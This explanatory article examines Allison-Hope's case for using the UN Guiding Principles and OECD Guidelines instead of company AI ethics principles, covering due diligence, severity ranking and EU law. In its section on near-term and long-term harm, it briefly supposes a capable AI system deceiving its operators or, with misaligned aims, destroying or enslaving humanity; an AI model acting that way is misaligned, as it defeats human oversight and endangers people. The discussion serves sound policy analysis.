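# Dunstan Allison-Hope's case for the UN Guiding Principles over voluntary AI ethics principles

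## Allison-Hope and the standards being compared

Dunstan Allison-Hope, a consultant on technology and human rights, argues that companies should manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) under existing international standards of business conduct instead of principles that each company writes for itself. The two main standards are the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (OECD Guidelines), which are recommendations from governments to companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have published their own AI principles.

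### Career and clients

Allison-Hope (2024), in *25 Insights, 25 Years*, looks back on a career that began in 1999 in the sustainability team of BT, the British telecommunications company, and continued from 2004 at BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which advises its member companies on their effects on people and the environment. From 2006 to 2008 Allison-Hope co-facilitated the negotiations behind the Global Network Initiative (GNI), through which technology companies, investors, civil society groups and academics agreed principles on freedom of expression and privacy. The GNI launched in October 2008, by BSR's account. The UNGPs did not yet exist, so the GNI's founders had to write their principles from scratch. Allison-Hope advocates using established standards but admits to feeling torn between that instinct and the instinct to draft new ones.

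BSR's list of publications shows that Allison-Hope was writing about the use of the UNGPs in the technology sector by July 2011, six weeks after the Council endorsed them, and about AI and human rights by 2018. Most of Allison-Hope's practical experience comes from human rights assessments, which examine, at one point in time, how a company, product or policy affects people's rights. Allison-Hope counts more than 120 of them, mainly for technology companies, including Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and AT&T. Their subjects include Facebook in Myanmar, end-to-end encryption at Meta, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Allison-Hope left BSR in 2024 and, according to Sancroft's profile *Dunstan Allison-Hope*, now works as an independent consultant.

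These companies were clients, so Allison-Hope saw product and policy decisions that outsiders seldom see. The work also gave Allison-Hope a professional stake in the argument, because a company that adopts the UNGPs needs the kind of assessment Allison-Hope has spent a career providing. Allison-Hope recognises a similar incentive elsewhere in the field. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, issued 1,700 pages of guidance on online safety, and Allison-Hope remarks that documents that long work well for "the lawyers, accountants, and consultants who get paid to read them".

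The 2024 paper is Allison-Hope's alone and rests, by its own description, on experience rather than research or interviews. The later *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025) has four co-authors, all of whom worked at Google when they contributed to it. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues selected its recommendations by what they call a repetition test, keeping the points that experienced practitioners make repeatedly. They describe the result as aspirational and do not assess how Google or any other company behaves. Both papers are therefore expert testimony, and neither method could show whether companies that follow the UNGPs do less harm than companies that follow their own principles.

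### The UN Guiding Principles

John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, developed the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The 31 principles apply to all states and to all companies, whatever their size, sector or location, and fall into three parts, called pillars.

The first pillar (Principles 1 to 10) is the state duty to protect. Governments must protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through laws, policies and courts. The second (Principles 11 to 24) is the corporate responsibility to respect. A company should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm it is involved in. This responsibility holds even where the local government neglects its own duty, and a company that fails to meet it cannot make up for that by doing good elsewhere. The third pillar (Principles 25 to 31)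 is access to remedy. People harmed by a business need some way, in court or outside it, to have the harm put right.

Under Principle 12, companies are expected to respect, at a minimum, the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and the fundamental labour rights recognised by the International Labour Organization. The Bill consists of the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the two covenants that turned it into treaty law, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The rights covered include privacy, free expression, equality before the law, health, education and fair conditions of work. Governments wrote these instruments to regulate their own conduct, and the UNGPs turn the same list of rights into a checklist for companies.

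How much a company must do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The company may cause the harm or contribute to it, or the harm may be directly linked to its products or services through a business relationship even though the company did nothing to bring it about. Suppose a bank buys an AI system to score loan applications, and the system wrongly turns down applicants from one ethnic group. The bank, as deployer (the organisation using the system), causes the harm by refusing the loans. The developer may have contributed by training the system on skewed lending records. The company that rents computing power to the developer is at most linked to the harm.

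Human rights due diligence is the process by which a company finds such harms and acts on them. Under the general terms set by Principle 17, it should begin as early as possible, while the parties are still drafting contracts, and continue for as long as the activity does. A company may include it in its ordinary risk management, but only if it looks beyond risks to itself. In the bank's case, due diligence is concerned with the risk that an applicant is wrongly refused, rather than the risk that the bank is sued.

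Principles 18 to 21 then divide the work into four steps:

1. Assess (Principle 18). The company works out who may be affected, which rights are at stake and how its plans could harm those people. It draws on human rights expertise and consults the people concerned. It repeats the exercise before a launch or a major change, and at intervals afterwards.
2. Act (Principle 19). The company gives someone responsibility and a budget. If it causes the harm, it stops. If it contributes, it ends its contribution and uses its leverage, meaning its power to change what another party does, to reduce the rest. If it is only linked to the harm, it uses whatever leverage it has, tries to gain more, and considers ending the relationship if that fails, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.
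3. Track (Principle 20). The company checks whether its response is working, with both figures and qualitative evidence, and with feedback from those affected.
4. Communicate (Principle 21). The company publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether its response is adequate, and reports formally where the risks are severe.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. If it finds that it has caused or contributed to harm, Principle 22 adds a duty to help put it right.

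The bank and the developer would each have to go through these steps, but they would see different things. Allison-Hope and colleagues use the financial industry to show that the developer knows more about how a system was first trained, while the deployer knows more about its inputs and outputs. The UN Global Compact's *Risks and opportunities from emerging technologies for human rights* extends the same logic to buyers, who should look into how a technology was developed before they purchase it.

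### The OECD Guidelines

The OECD Guidelines cover more ground than the UNGPs. Governments first adopted them in 1976, and the current text is OECD (2023). One of the eleven chapters covers human rights, and others cover employment, the environment, bribery, consumer protection, competition and tax. The human rights chapter closely follows the second pillar of the UNGPs. It makes the same distinction between causing, contributing to and being linked to a harm, and it also calls for a publicly available policy commitment, due diligence and remediation. A company can therefore take much the same approach to human rights under both standards.

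Each government that adheres to the Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and serves as a forum for disputes about them. The UNGPs created no such office, but their commentary lists the National Contact Points among the places where people can seek a remedy.

Since the 2023 update, the chapter on science and technology has also asked companies to carry out due diligence when they develop, finance, sell, license or use technology, and when they gather and use data. The OECD followed this with guidance specific to AI on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance has six steps and the UNGPs have four, but the substance barely differs, because the OECD counts the initial policy commitment and the final remediation as separate steps. The OECD also maps each step onto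 other AI risk frameworks, and finds that those frameworks cover stakeholder consultation and remedy less thoroughly. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch welcomed the approach but was disappointed that the text does not identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment, which companies must therefore identify themselves.

The OECD also issued a separate set of AI Principles in 2019. Governments agreed to those too, so they are not company AI principles in the sense used here. Allison-Hope and colleagues approve of the 2024 revision because it refers directly to the OECD's standards for responsible business conduct.

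### Company AI principles

Company AI principles are statements of values or rules for AI that a single company writes, publishes and can revise. They are usually short. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* lists six, including fairness, inclusiveness, transparency, and reliability and safety. Under fairness, Microsoft aims to design systems that maintain quality of service and minimise stereotyping based on demographics or culture.

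Some principles have been prohibitions. An earlier version of Google's *AI Principles* named four kinds of application that the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google added that "this list may evolve". In February 2025 the company announced a revised version without the list, in a post that Common Dreams (2025) carried. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with, among other things, widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. That wording was still in force on 24 September 2026, when ConductAtlas captured the page in *Google AI Principles*.

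Company principles and international standards share some vocabulary. Google's revised text, for example, includes the term "due diligence". But Google does not name the instrument that defines the term, and it decides for itself what level of oversight is "appropriate". A company can use both kinds of document. Principle 16 of the UNGPs calls on every company to publish its own policy statement, approved at the most senior level, and a set of AI principles could form part of that statement. Allison-Hope and colleagues likewise treat company principles as one of several kinds of framework that the older standards could improve, and do not ask companies to withdraw them.

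### What "voluntary" means here

A company breaks no law merely by ignoring the UN Guiding Principles or the OECD Guidelines, so the contrast with AI ethics principles is not between binding rules and voluntary ones. Ruggie's Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law. The state duty to protect restates obligations that governments already have, while the corporate responsibility to respect is an expected standard of conduct, separate from legal liability. The OECD describes observance of its Guidelines as "voluntary and not legally enforceable", although governments have a binding commitment to promote them and run the National Contact Points.

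The real differences are in who wrote the standard, who can change it and what procedures come with it. Google could drop its list of prohibited applications by its own decision, but no company can change the UNGPs that way. Even a supporter like Allison-Hope, who has proposed a fourth pillar on the opportunity to promote human rights, can only argue for it publicly. A company that accepts the UNGPs also takes on the whole sequence of assessing, acting, tracking, reporting and remedying, whereas a statement of values may come with no procedures unless the company adds them.

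Legislators have made parts of due diligence compulsory, especially in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires around twenty of the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to fundamental rights. They published their first reports in November 2024. The EU AI Act also imposes binding duties, although Allison-Hope and colleagues complain that it refers to neither the UNGPs nor the OECD Guidelines.

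The law closest to the UNGPs is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which obliges very large companies to look for and address harm to people and the environment across their operations and supply chains. When Allison-Hope wrote hopefully about such laws in March 2024, the directive was still a proposal. It entered into force that July, and the EU then cut it back before any company had to comply. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)* describes the changes, which took effect on 18 March 2026. They reduced the number of companies covered by about 70 per cent, to some 2,900, and removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so an injured person's right to sue now depends on national law.

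The directive's threshold for EU companies is now 5,000 employees and a turnover of more than 1.5 billion euros, according to CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus 1 Directive comes into force*, and fines cannot exceed three per cent of worldwide turnover. For companies from outside the EU, only EU turnover counts, so an American AI developer with a small staff could still be covered. Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law. Companies' due diligence duties begin on 26 July 2029, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update*.

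## Choosing the standard: why international rather than company-made

A company with no legal duty to follow either kind of standard needs a reason to prefer the UNGPs to its own principles. Allison-Hope has given several since 2018. Governments agreed the international standards, the list of rights is complete, courts and experts have spent decades interpreting it, and companies in different industries and countries can all use the same terms.

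### The position from 2018 to 2025

Allison-Hope and Mark Hodge published an early version of the case in May 2018, a month after Mark Zuckerberg told a US Senate hearing that Facebook had not taken a "broad enough view" of its responsibility. In *As artificial intelligence progresses, what does real responsibility look like?*, an article for the website OpenGlobalRights, they complained that no senator had pressed Zuckerberg on what a broader responsibility would mean in practice, and they offered the UNGPs as their own answer. They cited the Partnership on AI, the research institute AI Now and the ethics principles of several industry bodies as signs that the field was already moving in the right direction, not as rivals to the UNGPs.

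BSR followed with three working papers on 28 August 2018. In the announcement, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Allison-Hope called the pace of new ethics principles "extremely impressive" and asked for three enhancements. Companies should make human rights an essential part of their AI policies, companies outside the technology industry should take part, and everyone should use the human rights field's due diligence methods, although he said those would need "significant stretching and innovation".

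The first of the papers, Allison-Hope and Hodge's *Paper 1* (2018), lists ten beliefs based on the UNGPs. One is that every company in the AI value chain has responsibilities, including those that only buy AI systems. Another is that people whose rights an AI system violates should have access to remedy. A third is that responsible conduct extends to the business model a company uses to take AI to market. That goes beyond a list like Microsoft's, which mainly describes qualities an AI system should have.

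The tone had changed by March 2024. Writing alone, Allison-Hope described human rights instruments as the best available checklist for assessing a new technology, "far outperforming newly created ethics-based approaches and frameworks", and concluded that modern technology needs no new framework. The 2025 paper contains no such comparison. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines as the foundation for managing AI risk, and treat company principles as something to improve. The recommendation barely changed in seven years, but the 2025 wording is milder, which may reflect a change of mind or the co-authors, who came from a company with its own AI principles.

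### International agreement

Allison-Hope values the grounding of human rights in international law but says little about why it matters that governments agreed to them. Kate Jones explains why at length in *AI Governance and Human Rights* (2023), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House. Ethics is a branch of philosophy, so it has many possible versions, and none has authority over the others. Jones quotes the human rights lawyer Philip Alston: "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours". Most sets of AI ethics principles also come from Europe and North America. By contrast, every state is a party to at least some of the core human rights treaties, and every UN member takes part in periodic reviews of its record.

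There is also a practical argument for using existing norms. Jones doubts that governments could agree on new ones in the current political climate, and sees no evidence that a universal agreement on AI ethics would be easier to reach than the human rights agreements of the 1940s. According to a United Nations University article that cites Allison-Hope and Hodge, adapting an existing mechanism often takes less time than establishing a new one.

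Company principles can change much faster, as two recent examples show, though Allison-Hope uses neither. Google dropped its list of prohibited applications in February 2025. Allison-Hope and colleagues cite the 2018 version in their list of company efforts but do not discuss the revision. OpenAI has repeatedly revised its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, since first publishing it in May 2024, and says it will keep updating the document as it learns.

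Allison-Hope and colleagues accept that the power to revise can be useful when a technology changes quickly. They point out that legislators drafted the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act before generative AI became prominent, so those laws may not deal well with its effects. They propose putting broad goals and general processes into law and leaving most technology-specific detail to industry standards that are easier to update, such as the technical standard for certifying the source and history of images and video. A company's own rules could similarly supply detail under an international standard, but a problem arises when the company can also rewrite the main commitment those rules are meant to carry out.

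International agreement has limits as well. Governments agreed that people have a right to privacy, but not on what that right requires of a company that trains a language model. Jones concedes that the universality of human rights is increasingly contested, and Allison-Hope, a self-described internationalist, finds optimism about international cooperation "much harder to maintain" than it once was.

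### A complete list of rights

People who draw up their own list of AI harms are likely to include the ones they already have in mind. An assessor who works from the international instruments has to check whether the product could affect each right in them. Allison-Hope reports that this has revealed "surprises" on countless occasions.

A company whose principles deal with the fairness and reliability of its models could easily overlook the people who label its training data. An assessor who started from the right to fair working conditions would consider these workers. The OECD notes that this kind of data work has involved harmful labour practices.

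The argument is plausible, but Allison-Hope does not describe any of the surprises or identify an ethics framework that missed them. Part of the advantage may also come from length, since almost any long list will cover more risks than a list of six principles. A proper test would have two teams assess the same product, one using human rights instruments and the other a detailed ethics framework, and compare the risks they found. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 paper reports such a test.

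Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also requires them to assess risks to society, including illegal content and effects on civic discourse and public health. Allison-Hope and colleagues welcome the first requirement but call the second unnecessary duplication, because the right to vote and the right to health already cover the same risks.

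That is true only if every harm to society also appears as a harm to somebody's rights. Yuval Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, observes that many of AI's effects are dispersed and hard to see, so procedures that depend on an individual victim are largely ineffective. Some harms also build up gradually. Participants at a July 2026 meeting in Geneva, summarised in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), argued that the cumulative impact of data centre construction or mass surveillance can make a use of AI unacceptable.

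Jones partly answers this by pointing out that human rights law prohibits structural discrimination as well as unfair treatment of one person by another, and that due diligence is meant to protect everyone, including people who never complain. This answer works for harms to an identifiable group, but less well for a general decline in the quality of public debate, where it is hard to say whose right a company has infringed.

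### Decades of interpretation

Courts, UN committees and independent experts have built up a large body of decisions on what each right requires. To show why this is useful, Jones gives the example of software widely used in US hospitals. Researchers found in 2019 that it referred black patients to specialised care less often than white patients. It used past spending to predict who was ill, and less money had been spent on the care of black patients.

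A company with a principle of "fairness" would still have to decide whether this was unfair, because the software applied the same rule to everyone. Discrimination law already has a test for such cases. Treating people the same is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without an objective justification.

The law also has a method for resolving conflicts among rights and other interests. For example, when the UN Human Rights Committee considers a restriction on peaceful assembly, it asks whether the restriction interfered with the right, whether it was lawful, and whether it was necessary for and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Allison-Hope used similar principles when assessing end-to-end encryption at Meta and found them "very practical", but accepted that they leave some business decisions open.

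But most of these decisions concern governments, so a company has to work out for itself how they apply to it. Shany also warns against relying too heavily on judges and expert bodies to reinterpret old treaties, because this could overload norms that governments created for other purposes.

### A common vocabulary

A bank or hospital that buys an AI system probably knows little about the specialist literature on responsible AI. It is more likely to know the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines, which apply to every industry. Allison-Hope and colleagues argue that these standards therefore give developers and deployers common terms. They also expect shared standards to reduce the number of "similar-but-slightly-different" regulations that companies face across countries.

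This depends on whether the people who write AI rules use the same standards. The authors compare four prominent frameworks and find that practice varies:

| Framework | Link to international standards | Assessment by Allison-Hope and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Uses the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as a reference point | A sound baseline, complicated by separate categories of risk to society |
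| EU AI Act (2024) | Refers to neither the UNGPs nor the OECD Guidelines | Makes it more likely that companies will use fragmented methods |
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of NIST, the US standards institute | Refers to neither | The US State Department published a supplement in 2024 that made the link, but it has since been archived |
| OECD AI Principles (revised 2024) | Refer directly to the OECD's standards for responsible business conduct | A good example to follow |

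The comparison covers only references in the text, not how companies behave under each framework. A missing reference to the UNGPs does not mean human rights are missing. Jones, writing while the AI Act was still a draft, credited the EU with placing human rights at its core.

Using the same terms does not guarantee the same practice either. Google, for example, used "due diligence" without defining it. In 2026, participants at the Geneva meeting were still asking for a common understanding of technical and human rights terms, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026).

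### The evidence for the 2025 recommendations

Allison-Hope and colleagues compare their repetition test to saturation in qualitative research, the point at which further interviews produce nothing new. The test is weaker than this comparison suggests, because researchers normally look for saturation in what other people tell them, while Allison-Hope and colleagues selected points from their own professional advice. Experts who learned the same standards will tend to repeat the same advice, whether or not it reduces harm.

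Google paid for Allison-Hope's work on the paper, according to the acknowledgements. A company that operates in so many countries would benefit from fewer separate regulations to follow, one of the outcomes the authors promise. Other recommendations are less convenient for Google. The authors want risk assessments to allow for "getting to no", meaning a company may decide to rethink a product completely or not to launch it.

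Sources without this connection support part of the argument. Jones reports that many sets of AI principles do not mention human rights, and that of those that do, only around 15 per cent use them as a framework. *Human rights based principles for AI governance and business* (Roehrl, 2024) cites a similar finding by the UN's B-Tech Project, which applies the UNGPs to digital technology. The project found that AI initiatives have tended to leave out the due diligence that the UNGPs expect. These findings are good evidence that human rights and due diligence are often missing, but they do not establish that companies which include them cause less harm.

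### Objections to human rights as the basis

Critics often object that human rights are too vague to guide engineers and were written for governments. Jones answers the first objection by citing human rights case law and its method for weighing competing interests. In response to the second, Allison-Hope and colleagues point out that the UNGPs exist to explain what companies should do.

These replies show that guidance exists, but companies do not necessarily use it. Shany finds that some of the major AI companies, including Meta, have adopted only very general human rights policies that do not specify which norms apply to their AI products or how. A human rights policy can therefore be as vague as a set of ethics principles. Even when a company has a detailed policy, the extent of its responsibility may be unclear. Allison-Hope admits that reasonable people can disagree about how far a company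 is connected to a harm when customers misuse its product, and about how to divide responsibility along a complex value chain.

Shany's most serious criticism is of the UN's human rights bodies. Many people expected them to help steer AI policy and hold technology companies to account, but Shany judges that these expectations "remain largely unmet". International documents on AI tend to be either very abstract or very technical. Shany therefore proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven principles, which would begin as non-binding "soft law".

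This challenges Allison-Hope's view that no new framework is needed, but it does not favour company principles. Shany wants more detailed international norms, partly so that companies have something specific to apply. UN bodies have since done some of this work. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) explains how the UNGPs apply to organisations that buy and use AI. In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on due diligence throughout the life of an AI system, but it focuses on what states should do, as CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* makes clear.

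Despite criticizing ethics, Jones considers human rights necessary but not sufficient, and treats them as a baseline to which companies may add ethical principles. The Chatham House recommendations therefore advise companies to continue their work on AI ethics. BSR's *Practitioner Guidance Human Rights Based AI Governance* similarly recommends including human rights in company AI principles to bring "clarity and consistency to nebulous principles". Both positions are closer to what Allison-Hope wrote in 2018 and 2025 than to his sharper comparison in 2024.

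### The proposed fourth pillar

Allison-Hope also thinks the UNGPs are incomplete. Their three pillars deal mainly with preventing and repairing harm, and many people in business think that is all they cover. In 2024 Allison-Hope proposed a fourth pillar, "the shared opportunity to promote human rights", to set out how companies can advance rights, often together with governments. Companies might design products that help people exercise their rights, argue for better public policy, or make people aware of how a technology could affect them.

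A 2021 BSR paper that Allison-Hope co-wrote presented the same idea as a new interpretation of the existing pillars, on the grounds that failing to promote human rights is itself a risk to those rights. Allison-Hope later decided that few business leaders would read the UNGPs closely enough to follow that reasoning, and that opportunities get more attention than risks inside companies.

The danger is that companies would advertise their good works and neglect the harm they cause. Allison-Hope calls this "rights-washing" and insists that benefits must never offset harms, as the UNGPs already require. The 2025 paper still argues that companies should address risks and opportunities together, but it does not propose a fourth pillar.

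### New guidance in 2026

The OECD's due diligence guidance for AI, published in February 2026, gives companies much of the practical detail that the general standards lack. It distinguishes between companies that supply inputs such as data, computing power and finance, companies that develop and operate AI systems, and companies that use them, and it gives practical examples for each step of due diligence. The OECD decided not to tie the guidance to a particular set of risks, so that it would not go out of date. The guidance therefore has no list of harms, which disappointed OECD Watch. OECD Watch also criticises the OECD for not discussing repressive governments as users of AI.

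The guidance gives Allison-Hope's argument official support, since the OECD intends it as a common reference point for frameworks in different countries. It also suggests that the advantage of the international standards is narrower than Allison-Hope claimed in 2024. The OECD finds that its approach broadly matches other AI risk management frameworks, and that a company that properly implements those frameworks will already meet many of its expectations, with stakeholder engagement and remedy the main exceptions. But the OECD examined detailed frameworks like NIST's, and a short list of company principles would probably compare less well.

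The B-Tech Project, which had earlier published a taxonomy of the human rights harms of generative AI, has turned to the design of individual products. At the Geneva meeting on 8 July 2026, it launched a programme with BSR for teams that build products on top of existing AI models. People consulted at the launch asked that the programme build on the UNGPs instead of creating separate processes, and that it write human rights requirements into the technical specifications engineers already use. The OECD's representative argued that companies already have the due diligence framework they need, and that the problem is consistent implementation and enforcement. B-Tech and BSR plan to release a practical guide in early 2027, which could help with implementation but would not give anyone new enforcement powers.

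## Ranking harms by severity and keeping the ranking current

A company that checks a product against every recognised right will usually find more possible harms than it can deal with at once. Under the UNGPs, it should start with those that are worst for people. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend the same criteria for AI. Allison-Hope's own 2024 paper adds a preference for addressing near-term harms first, which is harder to derive from those criteria.

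### The severity criteria

The assessor first writes down how the product could affect each right. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), published after Allison-Hope left the organisation, recommends describing each harm specifically, for example that a model may leak personal data from its training set. The assessor then removes any rights that the product does not affect.

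The assessor next judges how severe each remaining harm is. The United Nations commentary on Principle 14 gives three criteria, which the United Nations human rights office defined in a 2012 interpretive guide:

- Scale is how grave the harm is.
- Scope is how many people it affects or will affect, including people who suffer only later.
- Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts only to the extent that it can achieve this.

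A harm can be severe on one criterion alone. Under Principle 24, the company acts first on the most severe harms and on those that delay would make irremediable. The human rights office gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers. If a remedy takes too long, they may have to move away to find other work, and reinstating them becomes harder. The company must then work down the ranking until it has dealt with every harm.

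Companies rank harms rather than rights because human rights law has no hierarchy of rights. A company therefore cannot decide that privacy always matters less than health. Severity is also relative to the other harms the company has found, so the same harm could rank first at one company and tenth at another.

### Cost to the company and likelihood

Companies normally rank risks by what they stand to lose. The United Nations human rights office rejects this approach for human rights, and specifically rules out simply weighing the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of being held to account for it. Such a comparison would favour people who can sue or attract publicity. Someone jailed overnight because of a false face match has no contract with the software's developer, and may never find out which company made it.

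Ordinary risk management gives probability about as much weight as severity. In the UN human rights office's guidance, severity matters most, and a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe harm lower priority. Probability can sometimes help decide the order, but whether a company may wait to address a harm depends mainly on whether it could still repair the harm later.

Practitioners tend to give likelihood a larger role. Allison-Hope defined "salience", the field's term for how important it is to address a harm, by scale, scope, irremediability and likelihood. BSR uses the same four criteria and says that, under the UNGPs, companies should start with the harms that are "most severe and likely". Principle 24 does not mention likelihood, and neither do Allison-Hope and colleagues when they list the criteria in the 2025 paper.

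### A worked example

In an invented example, a company sells three AI products and has identified one possible harm from each. Its customer service chatbot gives most users misleading answers about minor matters, which the company can easily correct. Its hiring tool unfairly rejects a moderate number of job applicants, and employers could reconsider only some of them. Its face recognition software could produce a false match that leads the police to arrest the wrong person, who would never get back the time spent in custody. The company scores each harm from 1 to 5 on each criterion, where 5 is the worst.

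| Harm (invented) | Scope | Scale | Irremediability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading chatbot answers | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Unfair rejection of job applicants | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Wrongful arrest after a false match | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

Wrongful arrest comes first if the company adds the scores, but unfair rejection does if it multiplies them. Multiplication favours harms whose three scores are close together, because a 3 for scope triples the product of the other two scores, while a 1 leaves it unchanged.

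The company could also rank each harm by its highest score, since one criterion is enough to make a harm severe. Wrongful arrest and misleading answers would then tie at 5, and unfair rejection would come last. But few people would consider a minor wrong answer worse than losing a chance at a job.

The UNGPs prescribe no formula, and a 4 for scale does not mean twice as much suffering as a 2. Many people would rank the arrest first because it is so grave. That ranking depends on how much gravity should count against the number of people affected, which the company has to decide whichever formula it uses.

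Likelihood can change the order again. Suppose the company puts the chance of a wrongful arrest below 10 per cent, the lowest of BSR's five likelihood levels, while the misleading answers and unfair rejections are already happening, the highest level. Adding likelihood as a fourth score of equal weight gives 14 for the rejections, 12 for the misleading answers and 11 for the arrest. The arrest falls from first place to last, mainly because it is improbable. The UN human rights office warned against this kind of result.

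### BSR's published method

BSR publishes sample five-point scales for each criterion, designed to fit the systems companies already use for business risks. These scales differ from the invented example in ways that affect the ranking.

BSR's sample scale measures scope as a share of the "relevant population", and a harm reaches the middle level only if it affects a majority. So an error that misled 30 million of a chatbot's 100 million users would rate lower on scope than one that affected 60 of the 100 applicants for a job. An assessor can correct for this, because BSR adapts the scales to each assessment and sometimes uses numerical ranges.

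A harm gets the top score for scale if it is irreversible, so irreversibility counts under both scale and remediability. If the wrongful arrest had lasting but not irreversible effects, its score for scale would fall to 4 and its sum to 9, the same as for unfair rejection.

BSR considers scoring helpful but does not want numbers to constrain an assessor's professional judgement. The severity of a general-purpose chatbot's errors, for instance, depends heavily on where people use it. Small harms can also accumulate. One image that reproduces a gender stereotype may do little damage, but BSR warns that a tool that consistently produces such images could contribute to a rise in gender-based violence. The low score for misleading chatbot answers might therefore be wrong over a longer period.

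Outsiders have had little chance to see how assessors use this discretion. By February 2025, BSR and others had carried out many standalone human rights assessments of AI for companies, but none had been published in full.

### Why benefits cannot offset harms

The severity scores leave out a product's benefits, in line with the United Nations commentary on Principle 11, which rules out offsetting. The United Nations human rights office explains that human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so a saving in one place can make up for an emission in another, but a medical chatbot that helps one person does nothing for someone else in a police cell.

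Allison-Hope and colleagues accept that benefits can support a decision to go ahead if they significantly outweigh the harms and the company still addresses those harms. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) also rejects "risk tolerance", the practice of accepting a certain amount of risk and doing little or nothing about it. It concedes, however, that perfect mitigation is impossible.

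Measures that protect one right can restrict another. For example, a filter that protects people from discrimination might limit access to information by stopping a chatbot from explaining why a racial slur is offensive, because the question contains the slur. BSR handles these conflicts through "counterbalancing", in which a company applies the tests that human rights courts use, such as necessity and proportionality, to its own restrictions.

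Offsetting would let the company weigh total benefits against total harms, whereas counterbalancing requires it to keep each restriction as small as possible. The distinction could be hard to maintain, because a company can describe almost any benefit as a contribution to some right, such as health or education.

Allison-Hope and colleagues agree with the rule against offsetting but think it can divide a company's staff. Some employees develop technology "for good" without risk specialists and may overlook its dangers. Others assess risks, but only after the designers have made the important decisions. Allison-Hope described the same split in 2024. He wanted leaders to have a mandate covering both risks and opportunities, and legal, audit and finance teams to take on more of the compliance work. Neither paper shows that the rule causes the split. Companies may also separate the two kinds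 of work for other reasons, such as keeping reviewers independent.

### Near-term and long-term harm

In the debate about which AI risks deserve most attention, Allison-Hope's instincts in the 2024 paper are "firmly towards" the school that emphasises harm AI already does, such as bias and surveillance in workplaces, criminal justice and social media. The other school emphasises long-term dangers, including that an AI system whose aims conflict with human values could destroy or enslave humanity.

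The third of BSR's 2018 working papers called for methods that could deal with uncertain future impacts as well as known present ones, according to the summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Implementing human rights due diligence*.

The severity criteria do not favour near-term harms. A catastrophe that killed everyone would score 5 for scope, scale and irremediability, and would rank first whether the company added or multiplied the scores. Under the UN human rights office's guidance, a low probability alone would not lower its rank.

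The UNGPs offer some support for Allison-Hope's preference. According to the United Nations commentary on Principle 18, the purpose of an assessment is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of ...". A disaster caused by a system that nobody has built is hard to describe that specifically. People whom AI has already harmed also need a remedy now. But due diligence covers potential harms as well as actual ones, and a company should begin it as early as possible, so a developer trying to build such a system could not leave the disaster out of its assessment.

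Allison-Hope makes the long-term risks seem more remote by defining artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical agent that can do any task a human can and is also self-aware and conscious. An AI system could cause a catastrophe without being conscious.

Allison-Hope argues that near-term work prepares people for the long term. It lets them develop and test mitigations, establish guardrails and improve regulation, all of which they will need if larger risks emerge. Scenario planning, which the long-term school uses, can also help a company identify near-term risks under several plausible futures.

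This argument is persuasive when the problem is how a company makes decisions, because managers who have cancelled a biased hiring tool will probably find it easier to cancel something more dangerous. It is less persuasive for technical safeguards, because testing a hiring tool for bias shows little about whether a more capable system would deceive its operators. People also have to survive the first serious failure to learn from it. The argument is therefore a good reason to work on near-term harms, but a weak reason to postpone work on catastrophic risks.

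### "How" and "what"

Allison-Hope admits that human rights define "how" a company should do business but do not always determine "what" business it should do, so even a good ranking of harms can leave a company's main decision unresolved.

One example is whether to make a generative AI model open, so that outsiders can download and modify it, or keep it closed. More researchers can look for risks in an open model, but bad actors can also obtain it more easily. Allison-Hope finds that people broadly agree about these effects but not about which option is better for human rights, so the decision has to depend on other factors. Decisions about selling to the police or the military can be just as difficult, and sometimes the answer is to go ahead only under certain conditions.

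The severity criteria may help more here than Allison-Hope suggests. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Principle 24's emphasis on irremediable harm is therefore a reason to start with a closed model, at least if misuse could kill people. This reason is not decisive, because a closed model could also do permanent damage through a flaw that outside researchers would have caught.

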